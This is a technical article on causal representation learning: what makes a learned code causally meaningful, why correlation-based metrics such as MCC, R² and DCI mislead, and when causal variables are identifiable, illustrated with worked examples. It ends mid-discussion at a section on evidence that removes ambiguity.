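# What makes a learned representation causally meaningful rather than merely correlated with causal variables

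## Correlation and causation in learned representations

A learned representation is the vector of numbers that a trained model computes from an input. For example, a neural network that receives a photograph turns millions of pixel values into a much shorter list of numbers, then does the rest of its computation on that list. The part of the network that produces the list is the encoder, and an entry or group of entries in the list is a code. Training shapes the codes to serve some task. *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (Li, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual approach as choosing what the vector has to preserve, such as enough information to predict a label or rebuild the input. This approach does not require a code to correspond to any one thing in the world.

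Some codes do correspond to something anyway, but it is hard to say what. A causal variable is a quantity in a system that someone could change on its own, and changing it would alter other quantities. For example, rain is a causal variable because more rain makes roads wetter. A code may rise and fall with rain because it responds to rain, or because it responds to something that usually accompanies rain. The two cases can look almost identical while conditions stay as they were during training, but they differ when conditions change.

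### Rain, a wet road and a camera

A network receives one picture a day from a camera pointed at a stretch of road. The variable Z1 is 1 if it rains that day and 0 if not, and Z2 is 1 if the road is wet and 0 if it is dry. Rain wets the road, and a water truck occasionally does too. Over 100 days, it rains on 30, and the truck wets the road on 5 of the other 70. One of the network's codes, C, equals 1 whenever the road looks wet.

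| Days | Rain (Z1) | Road (Z2) | Code C | Does C match rain? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 1 | 1 | 1 | yes |
| 5 | 0 | 1 (truck) | 1 | no |
| 65 | 0 | 0 | 0 | yes |

C matches the weather records on 95 days out of 100, so someone who compares the two might conclude that C encodes rain.

Suppose that someone hoses down the road every morning for the next 100 days, and that it still rains on 30 of them. The code C equals 1 on all 100 days, so it is right about rain on only 30, while a code fixed at 0 would be right on 70. The camera and the network have not changed. C correctly indicated whether the road was wet on all 100 days before the hosing and all 100 days during it. It encoded wetness all along, but wetness and rain differed on only five days in the original record.

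A structural causal model of the road helps us say exactly what the hose changed. The model is a set of equations, one per variable, and each equation gives its variable as a function of the variable's direct causes and a noise term that stands for everything left out.

- Z1 := U1
- Z2 := 1 if Z1 = 1 or U2 = 1, and 0 otherwise
- C := Z2

U1 is whatever determines the weather, and U2 is the truck's schedule. We assume that the schedule does not depend on the weather and that the truck passes on one day in 14, which accounts for the 5 dry days when it passes. It also passes on about two rainy days, when it makes no difference. The sign ":=" marks an assignment with a direction. Rain appears in the equation for the road, but not the other way around.

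An intervention sets a variable from outside by replacing its equation with a constant and leaving every other equation alone. The hosing is written do(Z2 = 1), and it replaces the model's second line with Z2 := 1. The first and third lines are unchanged, so the weather is unaffected and C responds to the hosing. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) makes the same point with a gas grill. If a cook lights the grill with kerosene and a match, the meat cooks according to the new flame, but the gas knob does not move.

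Seeing a wet road therefore supports a different conclusion about rain than wetting the road does. Of the 35 wet days in the original record, 30 were rainy, so P(Z1 = 1 | Z2 = 1) = 30/35, or about 0.86. When a hose wets the road, P(Z1 = 1 | do(Z2 = 1)) is 0.30, the overall frequency of rain. *Graphical Models for Probabilistic and Causal Reasoning* (Pearl, 2014) gives a similar example with a garden sprinkler. Someone who finds the sprinkler running can infer that the season is dry and that it probably did not rain, but someone who has just switched it on can infer neither.

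Whether a test reveals that C tracks wetness rather than rain depends on the intervention. If we made it rain every day, the road would be wet every day, and C would match rain 100 times out of 100. Changing only the rain would therefore not reveal the difference. It appears when wetness changes without rain, or when rain falls without wetting the road, as it would if a tent covered the road.

### Confounders

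Rain wets roads and leads pedestrians to open umbrellas, so wet roads and open umbrellas are correlated although neither causes the other. Rain is a confounder here, a common cause that makes two variables correlate. A code that represented the number of open umbrellas would predict wet roads fairly well, but closing every umbrella would leave the roads just as wet.

A correlation can be strong enough to be mistaken for causal knowledge. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello et al., 2021) gives the example of the number of storks, which predicts human birth rates in Europe reasonably well. Storks might bring babies, babies might attract storks, or a third factor such as economic development might drive both. Observing the two quantities is not enough to distinguish these possibilities without further assumptions.

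A confounder can also reverse the apparent direction of an effect. *On Pearl's Hierarchy and the Foundations of Causal Inference* (Bareinboim, Correa et al., 2020) describes an invented population in which a quarter of the people are naturally resistant to a disease. Most resistant people show a symptom that nobody else shows, and doctors tend to prescribe a drug when they see it. The drug helps resistant patients and harms the others. In the records, 74% of those who took the drug survived, compared with 32% of those who did not. But if everybody took it, only 25% would survive, and if nobody did, 40% would. The drug looks beneficial in the records because it went mostly to people who were going to do well. A network trained on those records would correctly predict a higher chance of survival for a patient already on the drug, but a doctor who treated that prediction as a reason to prescribe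 it would do harm.

### Three levels of causal question

In *Theoretical Impediments to Machine Learning With Seven Sparks from the Causal Revolution*, Pearl (2018) sorts questions into three levels (association, intervention and counterfactual) by the kind of information needed to answer them. All three kinds of question arise about the code C.

The level of association concerns how much seeing one thing should change one's belief in another. In the table, observing C = 1 raises the probability of rain from 0.30 to 0.86. Such conditional probabilities have the general form P(y | x), and passively collected data are enough to estimate them.

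An interventional question has the form P(y | do(x)), such as whether C will still match rain if somebody hoses the road. The 100-day record cannot answer this. Consider a rival model in which roads get wet on 35 days in 100 from causes other than rain, and a wet road then causes rain six times in seven. This model reproduces the table exactly. Under it, hosing the road every day would produce rain on about 86 days, and C would match rain on all of them. Under the true model, C would match rain on 30 days. People reject the rival model because they already know how weather works, but they often have no such background knowledge about the codes inside a network.

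The third level concerns what would have happened in a particular case. Suppose it rained on Tuesday and C was 1. Whether C would have been 1 without the rain depends on whether the truck came that day, which the camera's record does not show because the rain wet the road regardless. In the structural equations, the truck comes on one day in 14 whatever the weather, so the probability that C would still have been 1 is about 7%. If the dispatcher in fact cancels the truck whenever the forecast is bad, and Tuesday's forecast was bad, C would not have been 1.

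Information from a higher level answers questions at lower levels, but Bareinboim and colleagues prove that for almost all structural causal models, in a precise mathematical sense, data from one level leave questions at the levels above undetermined. Pearl concludes that a machine learning system that optimises some property of its observed data, and refers to nothing beyond the data, stays at the level of association whatever the property is. Improving the training objective or the fit therefore does not help by itself. *The Predictive-Causal Gap* (2026) studies encoders trained to predict a system coupled to its environment. A neural encoder had on average 99.3% less prediction risk than the best linear encoder, but its representation was no closer to the causal one.

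Solving this requires either additional assumptions about the mechanism or data collected under changed conditions. For example, adding a hundred days when a hose was used to the record would immediately expose C.

### Measuring a variable and using it

All the interventions so far have been on the road. But a network is also a causal system, and one can intervene inside it by overwriting a code and observing the output. The phrase "causally meaningful" therefore covers two separate questions: whether the code measures the causal variable in the world, and whether the network's output depends on the code.

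*The Third Pillar of Causal Analysis?* (Yao, Huang and colleagues, 2025) treats a learned code like an instrument reading, as a stand-in for a quantity that nobody observes directly, and writes each code as a function of the causal variables that feed into it. C is a function of one variable, wetness. A code that responded to both wetness and nightfall would be a function of two variables and would be entangled. This framework does not address whether the network uses the code.

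Causal representation learning is the field that set out to obtain such readings. Research on causality and research on machine learning developed separately, and work on causality mostly assumed that the variables were already given, as when an epidemiologist starts with one column for smoking and another for cancer. An image provides only pixels, so the variables have to be found. In 2021, Schölkopf and colleagues defined this task as discovering high-level causal variables from low-level observations. They write an observation as X = G(S1, …, Sn), where the S are the hidden causal variables and G is a nonlinear function that mixes them. The day's picture of the road is G applied to variables such as rain, wetness, daylight and traffic, and the encoder has to undo the mixing. Their motive was largely practical. Statistical models predict well under fixed conditions but can fail badly when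 conditions shift, whereas a model built on the right variables should need only local changes. Much of the theory since then concerns when data and assumptions allow those variables to be recovered uniquely.

A network can represent a variable accurately without using that representation to produce its output. Suppose the network in the example controls a roadside sign that tells drivers to slow down, and the sign lights up exactly when C = 1. Suppose the network also has a code R that detects falling drops and equals 1 on rainy days and on no others. R measures rain perfectly, with or without the hose, but the sign depends only on C, so overwriting R with any value leaves the sign unchanged. *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn* (2025) gives the general construction, in which the representation has two parts, one part contains a model of the world, and the output depends only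 on the other.

The reverse case is just as easy to build. Overwriting C flips the sign every time, so the network certainly uses C, but C measures wetness rather than rain. If the sign is instead connected to a code that equals 1 when the road is wet or when passing cars have their headlights on, the output depends entirely on a code that measures neither wetness nor headlights.

The only way to find out whether R affects the sign is to change R inside the network. This is easy to confuse with intervening on the rain itself. *Encoding, Decodability, and Use* (2026) proves that a readout may recover a state M from a representation even though P(output | do(M = m1)) = P(output | do(M = m2)) for every pair of values, meaning that setting M makes no difference to the output. That formula intervenes on M rather than on its representation. In the road example, intervening on rain would change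 the sign, because rain wets the road and C responds, even though R has no effect on the sign.

*Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) reports both mismatches in vision transformers trained to count objects. A vision transformer divides an image into patches and passes a vector for each patch, called a token, through a series of layers. In the final layer, probes (small classifiers trained on internal activations) accurately recovered the count from the tokens lying on the objects, but replacing those tokens did not change the network's answer. In the middle layers, replacing the object tokens changed the answer, although probes could recover little about the count from them. This second result shows that the middle-layer tokens affect the output, but not whether they carry the count in a form the probes missed or only pass along an intermediate signal.

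In a language model, a variable can be readable many layers before it affects the output. *Encoded Early, Used Late* (2026) studied how a model infers the expertise of its conversation partner. The inferred expertise was easiest to read at layer 8, but changing it there had no effect on the output. Changes began to have an effect only near layer 36. The study covered one model and 28 base conversations, so the exact layer numbers should not be expected to hold elsewhere.

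Written claims about networks often confuse the two questions. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, apply Pearl's levels to research on the internals of language models, using a chat model's refusal of requests as their example. If an activation predicts refusal, researchers can say that refusal is decodable from the layer, but not what the model computes there. If setting the activation changes how often the model refuses, they can make a claim about the effect under the conditions tested. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues graded 186 claims from 50 papers and found that roughly half could be read as claiming more than the evidence supports. Their grading mapped common verbs to levels, which is a rough method, and they attribute the gap to unsettled terminology rather than unreliable findings. "Encodes" is one of the ambiguous verbs. In the road example, a researcher who writes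 that the network encodes rain could mean R, which has no effect on the sign, or C, which controls the sign but gives a false reading for rain when someone uses a hose.

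## Why a high correlation with a causal variable proves little

Over the first 100 days on the road, the code C correlated strongly with rain (0.89), even though it encoded wetness. Papers on causal representation learning base many of their claims on numbers of this kind. Researchers generate data from causal variables whose values they know, train an encoder on the data, and score how well its codes match the true values. The score usually lies between 0 and 1, and they take a score near 1 as evidence that the encoder has recovered the variables.

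For *Who Guards the Guardians?* (2026), Joshi, Saulus and colleagues searched major machine learning venues for papers from 2020 to 2025 on causal representation learning and on nonlinear independent component analysis, a related field that usually assumes independent variables. Of the 62 papers they found, 25 relied on the mean correlation coefficient (MCC), 9 on R² and 2 on a measure called DCI. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* and *Towards Identifiable Representations under Misspecified Structure*, both from autumn 2026, still report MCC and R².

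### R² and the variables a code leaves out

R² is the share of a causal variable's variance that a regression model accounts for when it predicts the variable from one or more codes. It equals 1 if the predictions are perfect and 0 if they do no better than always guessing the average. For C and rain it is 0.80, but it drops to 0 while someone hoses the road every morning, because C then never varies.

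Researchers often treat a high R² as a sign that the codes contain the variable. *CausalVerse* (2025), which introduces a benchmark of simulated scenes, describes R² = 1 as "perfect block-wise identifiability", meaning that the codes recover a group of variables as a whole. *Identifiable World Models from Pretrained Diffusion Representations* describes the same value as perfect predictability. The second description is safer because a code can predict a variable it does not encode.

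Yao and colleagues work out how large this effect is when one variable causes another. Suppose that Z2 := aZ1 + e, where e is noise that averages zero and does not depend on Z1. A code copies Z1 exactly and contains nothing about e. The best prediction of Z2 from this code is aZ1, which has variance a²Var(Z1). The variance of Z2 itself is a²Var(Z1) + Var(e), so the code's score for Z2 is

R² = a²Var(Z1) / (a²Var(Z1) + Var(e)).

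With a = 1 and Var(Z1) = 1, the score is 1/1.1, or 0.91, when the noise has variance 0.1, and 1/10, or 0.10, when the noise has variance 9. The code is the same in both cases, so the difference comes entirely from how noisily Z1 causes Z2. A researcher going by the score might still conclude that the code had captured Z2 in the first case and left it out in the second.

The formula also predicts the scores of trained encoders. In a simulation by Yao and colleagues, a code that tracked Z1 almost perfectly also scored 0.75 and 0.80 for two variables it was meant to exclude. The first variable is 3Z1 plus noise of variance 3, and the second is 4Z1 plus noise of variance 4, so the formula gives 9/12 and 16/20.

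This leak causes trouble whenever a method is supposed to discard something. Gamella, Bing and Runge (2025), in *Sanity Checking Causal Representation Learning on a Simple Real-World System*, tested several methods on a light tunnel, an apparatus in which light passes through two rotating polarising filters to a camera. The experimenters set the brightness of three colours and the angles of the two filters, so they know the true values. One method should keep only the variables that two sets of measurements share. A discarded variable could score well above zero even if the method had worked, because the experimenters had chosen settings with causal relations between them. If the variables were independent, the discarded ones would score near zero. An erratum to the paper corrects, among other things, an earlier statement about how R² behaves in this test.

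R² has a different limitation when the regression uses all the codes at once. Suppose an encoder produces the codes 2Z2 + Z3 and Z2 + 2Z3. Each code mixes the two variables, but twice the first code minus the second equals 3Z2, and twice the second minus the first equals 3Z3. A linear regression can therefore recover both variables exactly, and R² is 1 for each. A high R² shows that the representation contains the information, but not whether any single code isolates it.

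A sufficiently flexible regression model can predict the variables even from raw pixels, as Eastwood, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2022) point out in *DCI-ES*. They trained autoencoders, networks that compress an input and then rebuild it, on images that varied in seven ways, and scored how well a regression model could predict the variables from each representation. The score was 0.75 for a representation with five dimensions, 0.92 for one with seven and 1.0 for one with a hundred, so such a score depends in large part on how wide the representation is.

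### The mean correlation coefficient and mixed codes

MCC is supposed to detect mixing, because it pairs each variable with a single code. Hyvärinen and Morioka proposed it as an evaluation score in 2016, according to *Sparse Shift Autoencoders for Identifying Concepts from Large Language Model Activations* (2025). The calculation starts with the correlation between every true variable and every code, ignoring the signs. An algorithm then finds the one-to-one pairing with the highest total, and MCC is the average correlation over the pairs:

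MCC = (1/d) · max over pairings π of Σ |corr(Zi, Cπ(i))|,

where d is the number of variables. The order of the codes makes no difference, and neither does their scale. If every code is a rescaled copy of a different variable, the score is 1.

Many researchers also rely on the converse. *ICE-BeeM* (2020), which proposes a method for recovering hidden variables, states, "A high MCC means that we recovered the true latents." *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* (2023) interprets a high score in nearly the same words for causally related variables. *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) more cautiously calls MCC a proxy.

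The codes 2Z2 + Z3 and Z2 + 2Z3 show what can go wrong. Let both variables have variance 1 and let ρ be the correlation between them. The covariance of Z2 with the first code is 2 + ρ, and the variance of that code is 4 + 1 + 4ρ. Their correlation is therefore

(2 + ρ) / √(5 + 4ρ).

By symmetry, Z3 has the same correlation with the second code, and this pairing gives higher correlations than the alternative, so the expression is also the MCC. It equals 2/√5, or 0.89, when the variables are uncorrelated and 2.9/√8.6, or 0.99, when ρ = 0.9, even though the encoder mixes the variables in the same proportions in both cases. The lowest possible score is 0.87, at ρ = −0.5, so this encoder would pass a threshold of 0.85 at any value of ρ.

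Averaging over more variables makes the mixing even harder to see. If the encoder also recovers a third, unrelated variable perfectly, the average score for all three is 0.93 when the two mixed variables are uncorrelated and 0.99 when they are correlated.

Yao and colleagues go further and state that MCC reaches its maximum of 1 for mixed codes of this form. That is too strong, since the score above is 0.89 for uncorrelated variables. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that the score of a linearly mixed encoder depends on ρ and approaches 1 only as ρ approaches 1 or −1. This correction matters less in practice, because trained encoders rarely score exactly 1 and nobody would treat a score of 0.99 as a failure.

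An encoder can score well even if it loses information. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues consider two codes that both equal Z2 + Z3. No one could recover either variable from them, but the MCC for Z2 and Z3 is √((1 + ρ)/2), which is 0.97 when ρ = 0.9. Rank correlation, a common variant that allows for curved relationships, has the same problem.

Correlation between the true variables inflates the MCC of a mixed encoder, and it also makes training more likely to produce one. *On Disentangled Representations Learned from Correlated Data* (Träuble, Creager and colleagues, 2020) studies generative models whose training assumes that the codes are independent of each other. It proves that if the true variables are correlated, such a model can match the distribution of the data perfectly only when its codes mix those variables.

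Some papers use the name MCC for a different calculation. *Disentangling Dynamical Systems* (2026) averages the highest R² that any single code achieves for each variable, without requiring a one-to-one pairing, so one code can count several times. In the earlier case, a code copies Z1, and Z2 is Z1 plus noise of variance 0.1. If the only other code is random, the code that copies Z1 has the highest R² for both variables, 1 and 0.91, and the average is 0.95. The usual MCC has to pair one of the variables with the random code, and gives about 0.5.

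### DCI disentanglement

Eastwood and Williams (2018), in *A Framework for the Quantitative Evaluation of Disentangled Representations*, proposed scores for disentanglement, completeness and informativeness (DCI) to replace visual inspection, which was then the usual way to judge whether codes were separate. Their method trains a regression model to predict each variable from all the codes, then measures how important each code is to each prediction. In a linear regression, for example, a code's importance is the size of its coefficient.

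Disentanglement measures whether each code matters for only one variable. For code i, let Pij be the share of its total importance that goes to variable j. The score of the code is

Di = 1 + Σj Pij log Pij,

with logarithms to the base d, the number of variables. A code that matters for one variable scores 1, and a code that matters equally for all of them scores 0. The overall score is an average that gives more weight to codes with more total importance, so that unused codes do not count. Completeness applies the same formula in the other direction and measures whether each variable depends on only one code. Informativeness measures how accurate the predictions are. Papers often report the disentanglement score alone.

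An exact linear regression on the codes 2Z2 + Z3 and Z2 + 2Z3 assigns two thirds of each code's importance to one variable and one third to the other. The disentanglement score is 0.08 regardless of ρ.

| Score for the codes 2Z2 + Z3 and Z2 + 2Z3 | ρ = 0 | ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| R², predicting each variable from both codes | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| MCC | 0.89 | 0.99 |
| DCI disentanglement, exact linear regression | 0.08 | 0.08 |

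DCI disentanglement detects the mixing that MCC misses, but its score is so close to zero that it barely distinguishes an encoder that kept all the information from one that kept none. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues found that even moderate mixing brings the score close to zero.

The score can also be too low for a perfect encoder. If one variable is exactly the cube of another, a flexible regression model can predict either variable from either code. The model spreads importance over both codes, so the score falls even though each code copies a single variable.

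The disentanglement score can also err in the other direction when a representation omits variables. The score is an average that gives no weight to a code that does not help predict any variable, or to a variable that no code can predict. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues prove that with unlimited data and independent variables, an encoder that copies some variables and drops the others has a disentanglement score of 1. In one of their simulations, though, the score fell as they dropped variables, and they do not explain why. One possible reason is that some versions of DCI, including the one in *DCI-ES*, rescale the importances for each variable to add up to 1, which gives weight even to a variable that no code predicts.

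Under stricter conditions, the scores do show that a representation has recovered the variables. Eastwood and colleagues prove that if there are as many codes as variables, all three DCI scores equal 1, and the regression assigns zero importance to exactly those codes it does not use, then each code is an invertible function of one variable. The proof also requires the regression function to be invertible and smooth. The disentanglement score alone does not support this conclusion, and few trained encoders score exactly 1 on any of the three.

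For scores below 1, the averaging can hide a specific failure. Träuble and colleagues trained 180 models on pictures of simple objects, in which they had made an object's size depend strongly on its viewing angle. In the model with the best DCI score, two codes each mixed size with angle. A separate score for each pair of variables, on which higher values mean more mixing, made the problem clear. Across the 180 models, it averaged 0.38 for size and angle, compared with a median of 0.09 for the other pairs.

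### Stress tests with constructed encoders

When a trained encoder gets a surprising score, the cause may be the encoder or the metric. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues removed this ambiguity by constructing encoders instead of training them. They drew values for the causal variables, typically 5 variables and 1,000 samples, and computed the codes from them by formula. Some encoders copied each variable, some mixed the variables, some dropped a few or spread each one over several codes, and one ignored the variables and returned random numbers. Because the researchers knew what every code contained, they could attribute any wrong score to the metric.

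They then compared the scores with four properties that a good one should have. The table gives their overall verdicts.

| Property | MCC | R² | DCI disentanglement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation between the variables does not change an encoder's score | fails | passes | partly |
| The score is 1 if the encoder keeps every independently varying variable, and lower otherwise | fails | partly | partly |
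| Extra codes do not change the score if the encoder recovers the same variables | fails | fails | fails |
| Random codes score near 0 | fails | passes | partly |

They also tested newer scores, including T-MEX, which Yao and colleagues built on conditional independence tests, and none had all four properties.

The experiments that found R² robust to correlation used encoders that kept all the information, for which R² stays at 1 whatever the correlation. When an encoder drops a variable, R² rises with the correlation. The code that copies only Z1 has an average R² of 0.55 over Z1 and Z2 when the noise in Z2 has variance 9, and 0.95 when it has variance 0.1. Joshi, Saulus and colleagues observe this themselves in a simulation with dropped variables. They recommend R² for correlated variables, which is reasonable for checking that an encoder has kept everything, but R² cannot show that the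 codes are separate.

The property about dropped variables is hard to satisfy because some variables are redundant. In an electrical circuit, voltage equals current times resistance, so an encoder that records current and resistance loses no information by omitting voltage. R² and DCI disentanglement detected a redundant variable when it was a function of one other variable, but no score detected one that depended on two. MCC also missed dropped variables because the researchers averaged it only over the pairs it could form, so an encoder that kept one variable out of ten scored 1.

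Extra codes can raise or lower a score. When an encoder represented each variable by its sine and cosine, the two codes together determined the variable, but MCC was only about 0.85 because it matches each variable to only one code. With ten codes per variable, MCC fell to about 0.65. Eastwood and Williams found similar codes in trained networks, including several that resembled sines and cosines of an object's viewing angle. For encoders that mixed all the variables, DCI disentanglement rose from about 0.42 with 1.5 times as many codes as variables to about 0.80 with ten times as many, although the codes were no less entangled. R² stayed high when the extra codes were plain copies but fell sharply when they were nonlinear functions of the variables.

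The most striking result concerns random codes. With half as many codes as samples, Joshi, Saulus and colleagues report an MCC of 0.83 for pure noise. The inflation arises because MCC selects the best match. In a sample of n observations, the correlation between a random code and an unrelated variable is rarely exactly zero, and it varies around zero with a standard deviation of about 1/√n. If there are m codes to choose from, the largest of these accidental correlations is typically around

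√(2 log m / n),

where log is the natural logarithm. MCC averages such maxima, so the formula gives a rough floor for the score of an encoder that has learned nothing.

The figure of 0.83 seems to come from very small samples and does not apply to every case with half as many codes as samples. The floors the researchers list match a case with 10 codes, where a ratio of one half means 20 samples. The formula gives 0.48 for that case, and they attribute the difference from 0.83 to approximations that are poor at this size. With 500 codes and 1,000 samples, the ratio is still one half, but the formula gives only 0.11. The researchers describe MCC as unreliable once there are more than a tenth as many codes as samples, and they mention a language model with 4,096 codes and a few hundred samples. With that many codes and 400 samples, the formula gives a floor of about 0.20, which would be a serious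 problem for a reported MCC of 0.3 but a minor one for 0.9.

They recommend computing every score a second time on random codes, with the same numbers of codes, variables and samples, and reporting the result as a baseline. This advice does not depend on the formula. R² stayed near zero in this test because the researchers fitted the regression on one part of the data and scored it on another. *Learning Linear Causal Representations from Interventions under General Nonlinear Mixing* uses a similar split for MCC, matching codes to variables on half of the samples and computing the correlations on the other half, where an accidental match has no advantage.

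### What a careful user can still learn

Low scores are often more informative than high ones. Gamella and colleagues ran one method on real images from the light tunnel and on simulated images produced from the same settings. Its MCC was 0.89 on the simulated images and 0.29 on the real ones. The true variables were correlated in both sets, which tends to raise the score, so the drop is good evidence that the method failed on the real images. The main exception is an encoder that spreads each variable over several codes. Its MCC may be low only because the metric pairs each variable with a single code.

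Scores are also useful for comparing encoders on the same data. *Synergies between Disentanglement and Sparsity* (2022) changed one property of an image at a time and observed how the codes responded. The encoders with higher MCC had visibly better separated codes, which the paper took as support for the score. The comparison becomes less reliable as the correlation between variables grows, because encoders that mix the variables and encoders that separate them then get nearly the same MCC.

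Reporting several scores together can show how a representation fails. *Unsupervised Causal Abstractions Discovery* (2026) reports MCC, R² and DCI, and notes that linear mixing affects MCC but not R². If R² is near 1 and DCI disentanglement is low, the representation probably contains the variables in mixed form. A small number of labelled examples can be enough to correct this. Träuble and colleagues used 100 to correct two codes that mixed size and viewing angle, which reduced the pair's score from 0.38 to 0.17.

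The best way to keep correlation between variables from inflating the scores is to compute them on data in which the variables are uncorrelated. *When are Post-hoc Conceptual Explanations Identifiable?* (2022) trained on correlated data but evaluated on uncorrelated samples. Gamella and colleagues also drew the variables independently for the final test of a method that assigns a group of codes to each variable. On the real images, the groups had an average R² of 0.09 for their own variables, while the highest R² for a variable assigned to a different group was 0.62. Because the variables were independent, correlation between them can't explain the 0.62, so the codes contained the wrong variable.

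Even on independent variables, MCC has to be very close to 1 to rule out mixing. A code equal to Z2 plus one seventh of Z3 still has a correlation of 0.99 with Z2. Drawing the variables independently also requires an intervention that breaks the causal links between them, which is easy in a simulation and possible in a light tunnel. A researcher who has only records of a system that nobody can manipulate must account for the correlations statistically, by checking whether a code still carries information about one variable once the others are known.

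## Recovering the variables themselves

The scores described so far all compare codes with the true values of the causal variables. Nobody has those values outside a simulation or a laboratory, so researchers try to prove in advance that a method can return only the right variables. This property is called identifiability, and it means that the data and assumptions allow only one answer, up to a stated set of harmless changes. A code for rain is identifiable if every encoder that fits the data and assumptions contains the same code, perhaps in different units or at a different position in the representation.

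*Identifiability of latent-variable and structural-equation models* (Hyvärinen, Khemakhem and Monti, 2023) illustrates identifiability with a simulated coin. A program draws a number from a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, and reports heads if the number is above zero. The probability of heads depends only on the ratio μ/σ. A mean of 1 with a standard deviation of 1 gives 84% heads, and so does a mean of 10 with a standard deviation of 10. From a million tosses, one could estimate the ratio very precisely but not the mean. The problem lies in the model, so neither more data nor a better method of analysis can solve it.

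### Why a good fit is not enough

Training an autoencoder reduces the squared difference between an input x and its reconstruction q(r(x)), where the encoder r maps the input to a code and the decoder q maps the code back to an input. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues point out that this loss does not determine the codes, because applying any invertible function to them leaves the reconstruction unchanged if the decoder first undoes that function.

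Suppose that a camera photographs parked cars. Z1 is how far to the right a car stands and Z2 is how light its paint is, both measured in standard deviations from the average. One encoder outputs Z1 and Z2 themselves. Another outputs a rotation of them:

C1 = 0.8 Z1 + 0.6 Z2

C2 = −0.6 Z1 + 0.8 Z2

For a car with Z1 = 2 and Z2 = 1, the rotated codes are C1 = 2.2 and C2 = −0.4. The matching decoder recovers Z1 = 0.8 C1 − 0.6 C2 = 2 and Z2 = 0.6 C1 + 0.8 C2 = 1, then draws the car as before. The two autoencoders have the same loss on every photograph, but in the rotated version, repainting the car changes both codes.

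Requiring the codes to be independent, as position and paint are, does not rule out a rotation if both variables are Gaussian. The joint density of two independent standard Gaussian variables depends only on Z1² + Z2², which a rotation does not change (2² + 1² and 2.2² + 0.4² both equal 5). The rotated codes are therefore also independent standard Gaussian variables.

Independence is enough to recover the variables when they are not Gaussian and the observation is a linear mixture of them. Adding independent variables generally brings the result closer to a Gaussian, so linear independent component analysis can recover the original variables by finding the combinations that are furthest from Gaussian. According to Hyvärinen and colleagues, Darmois and Skitovich proved in the 1950s that the answer is unique.

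A photograph is not a linear mixture of variables such as an object's position and color, and in 1999 Hyvärinen and Pajunen proved that independence is no longer enough to recover the variables when the mixing can be any smooth invertible function. Their argument uses a construction by Darmois, which can be illustrated with children's heights and weights. If we replace each child's weight with its percentile among children of the same height, the percentiles run evenly from 0 to 100 within every height group, so they are independent of height. Height and percentile together still determine weight. But we could equally keep weight and replace height with its percentile among children of the same weight. In both cases the two variables are independent and preserve all the information, so independence alone cannot determine which pair is the right one.

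*Foundations of Independent Component Analysis* (2026) states that any random vector with a positive density is a function of independent variables, in infinitely many ways. *Independent mechanism analysis, a new concept?* (2021) notes that the construction yields independent codes even when the true variables were dependent. A method that requires independent codes can therefore always find some, but they can't be rain and wetness, which are dependent. In *Publications*, an annotated list of papers, Hyvärinen limits the 1999 result to data without temporal structure and adds that the same work obtained a unique answer by strongly restricting the nonlinearity.

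Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, proved a related theorem about methods that learn only from unlabeled observations, such as images. If two or more variables are independent, with joint density p(z) = p(z1) · … · p(zd), then infinitely many invertible functions f give f(z) exactly the same distribution as z, even though every entry of f(z) depends on every entry of z. One such function converts each variable to a Gaussian, rotates the resulting vector, and converts back.

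So for any world in which z produces the images, there is another in which f(z) produces the same images with the same frequencies. A method trained on the images alone returns the same codes in both worlds, so if the codes separate the variables in one world, they mix them in the other. *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020) stresses that infinite data would not change this, but also that the theorem does not account for structure that real data may have. A method could still succeed if its built-in assumptions happened to match that structure.

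Locatello and colleagues trained more than 12,000 models with six methods on seven image data sets to see whether any would recover the variables by luck. Random seeds and training settings seemed to matter more than the choice of method, and they could not pick out the good models without labels. The experiment covers only the methods of its time on fairly simple images, but the theorem applies to any method that uses only the observations.

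### Harmless changes and harmful ones

No proof can show that an encoder recovers a variable completely, because nothing in the data determines whether a code for temperature should be in Celsius or Fahrenheit. A proof can only limit how the codes may differ from the variables. An equivalence class is the set of answers that fit the available evidence equally well, and theorems in this field usually describe it by a class of functions. If the codes equal h(Z), where Z is the list of true variables, the encoder identifies Z up to the class that h belongs to.

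Joshi, Saulus and colleagues illustrate three such classes with an electrical circuit, and Li and colleagues define a blockwise class. The examples below use a resistor's temperature T, the current I through it and, for the blockwise class, the light L in the room. The last column follows a proposal by Joshi, Mueller and colleagues about how much each task requires.

| Class | What h may do | Example of codes | Enough for |
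|---|---|---|---|
| Reordering and rescaling | Shuffle the variables and multiply each by a constant | −2I, 0.5T | All three tasks below |
| Elementwise nonlinear | Shuffle them and apply a separate invertible function to each | I³, tanh T | Editing a single fact |
| Affine | Mix them linearly and add constants, as long as the mixing is invertible | T + 2I, T − I + 3 | Linear classification |
| Blockwise | Mix variables invertibly within a group, but not between groups | T + I³, T − I³ and, separately, L³ | Steering a concept |

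A weighted sum of the codes can undo an affine mixture, so the mixture is good enough for a linear classifier and leaves R² at 1.

Steering needs more than this, because changing a network's activations along a concept's direction is meant to change only that concept. With the rotated codes for cars, raising C1 by 1 while holding C2 fixed moves the car 0.8 to the right but also lightens its paint by 0.6. A blockwise guarantee keeps the change within the group, which is enough if the whole group makes up the concept.

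Editing a single fact requires that it be encoded separately from other facts. If one block mixes a country's capital with its currency, overwriting the whole block can leave everything outside it unchanged, but changing the capital might also change the currency.

Joshi, Mueller and colleagues call elementwise recovery the strongest guarantee and hold that it covers the other cases. This is true when the variables are only rescaled, but not when elementwise recovery is nonlinear. If the codes are T³ and I, for example, the straight boundary T + I = 5 becomes a curve, which a linear classifier cannot represent. They leave open how weak a guarantee can be in practice before steering or editing becomes unreliable.

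### Evidence that removes the ambiguity

The impossibility results assume that all the data come from one distribution, with no evidence of what varied and what stayed the same. Most positive results add such evidence.

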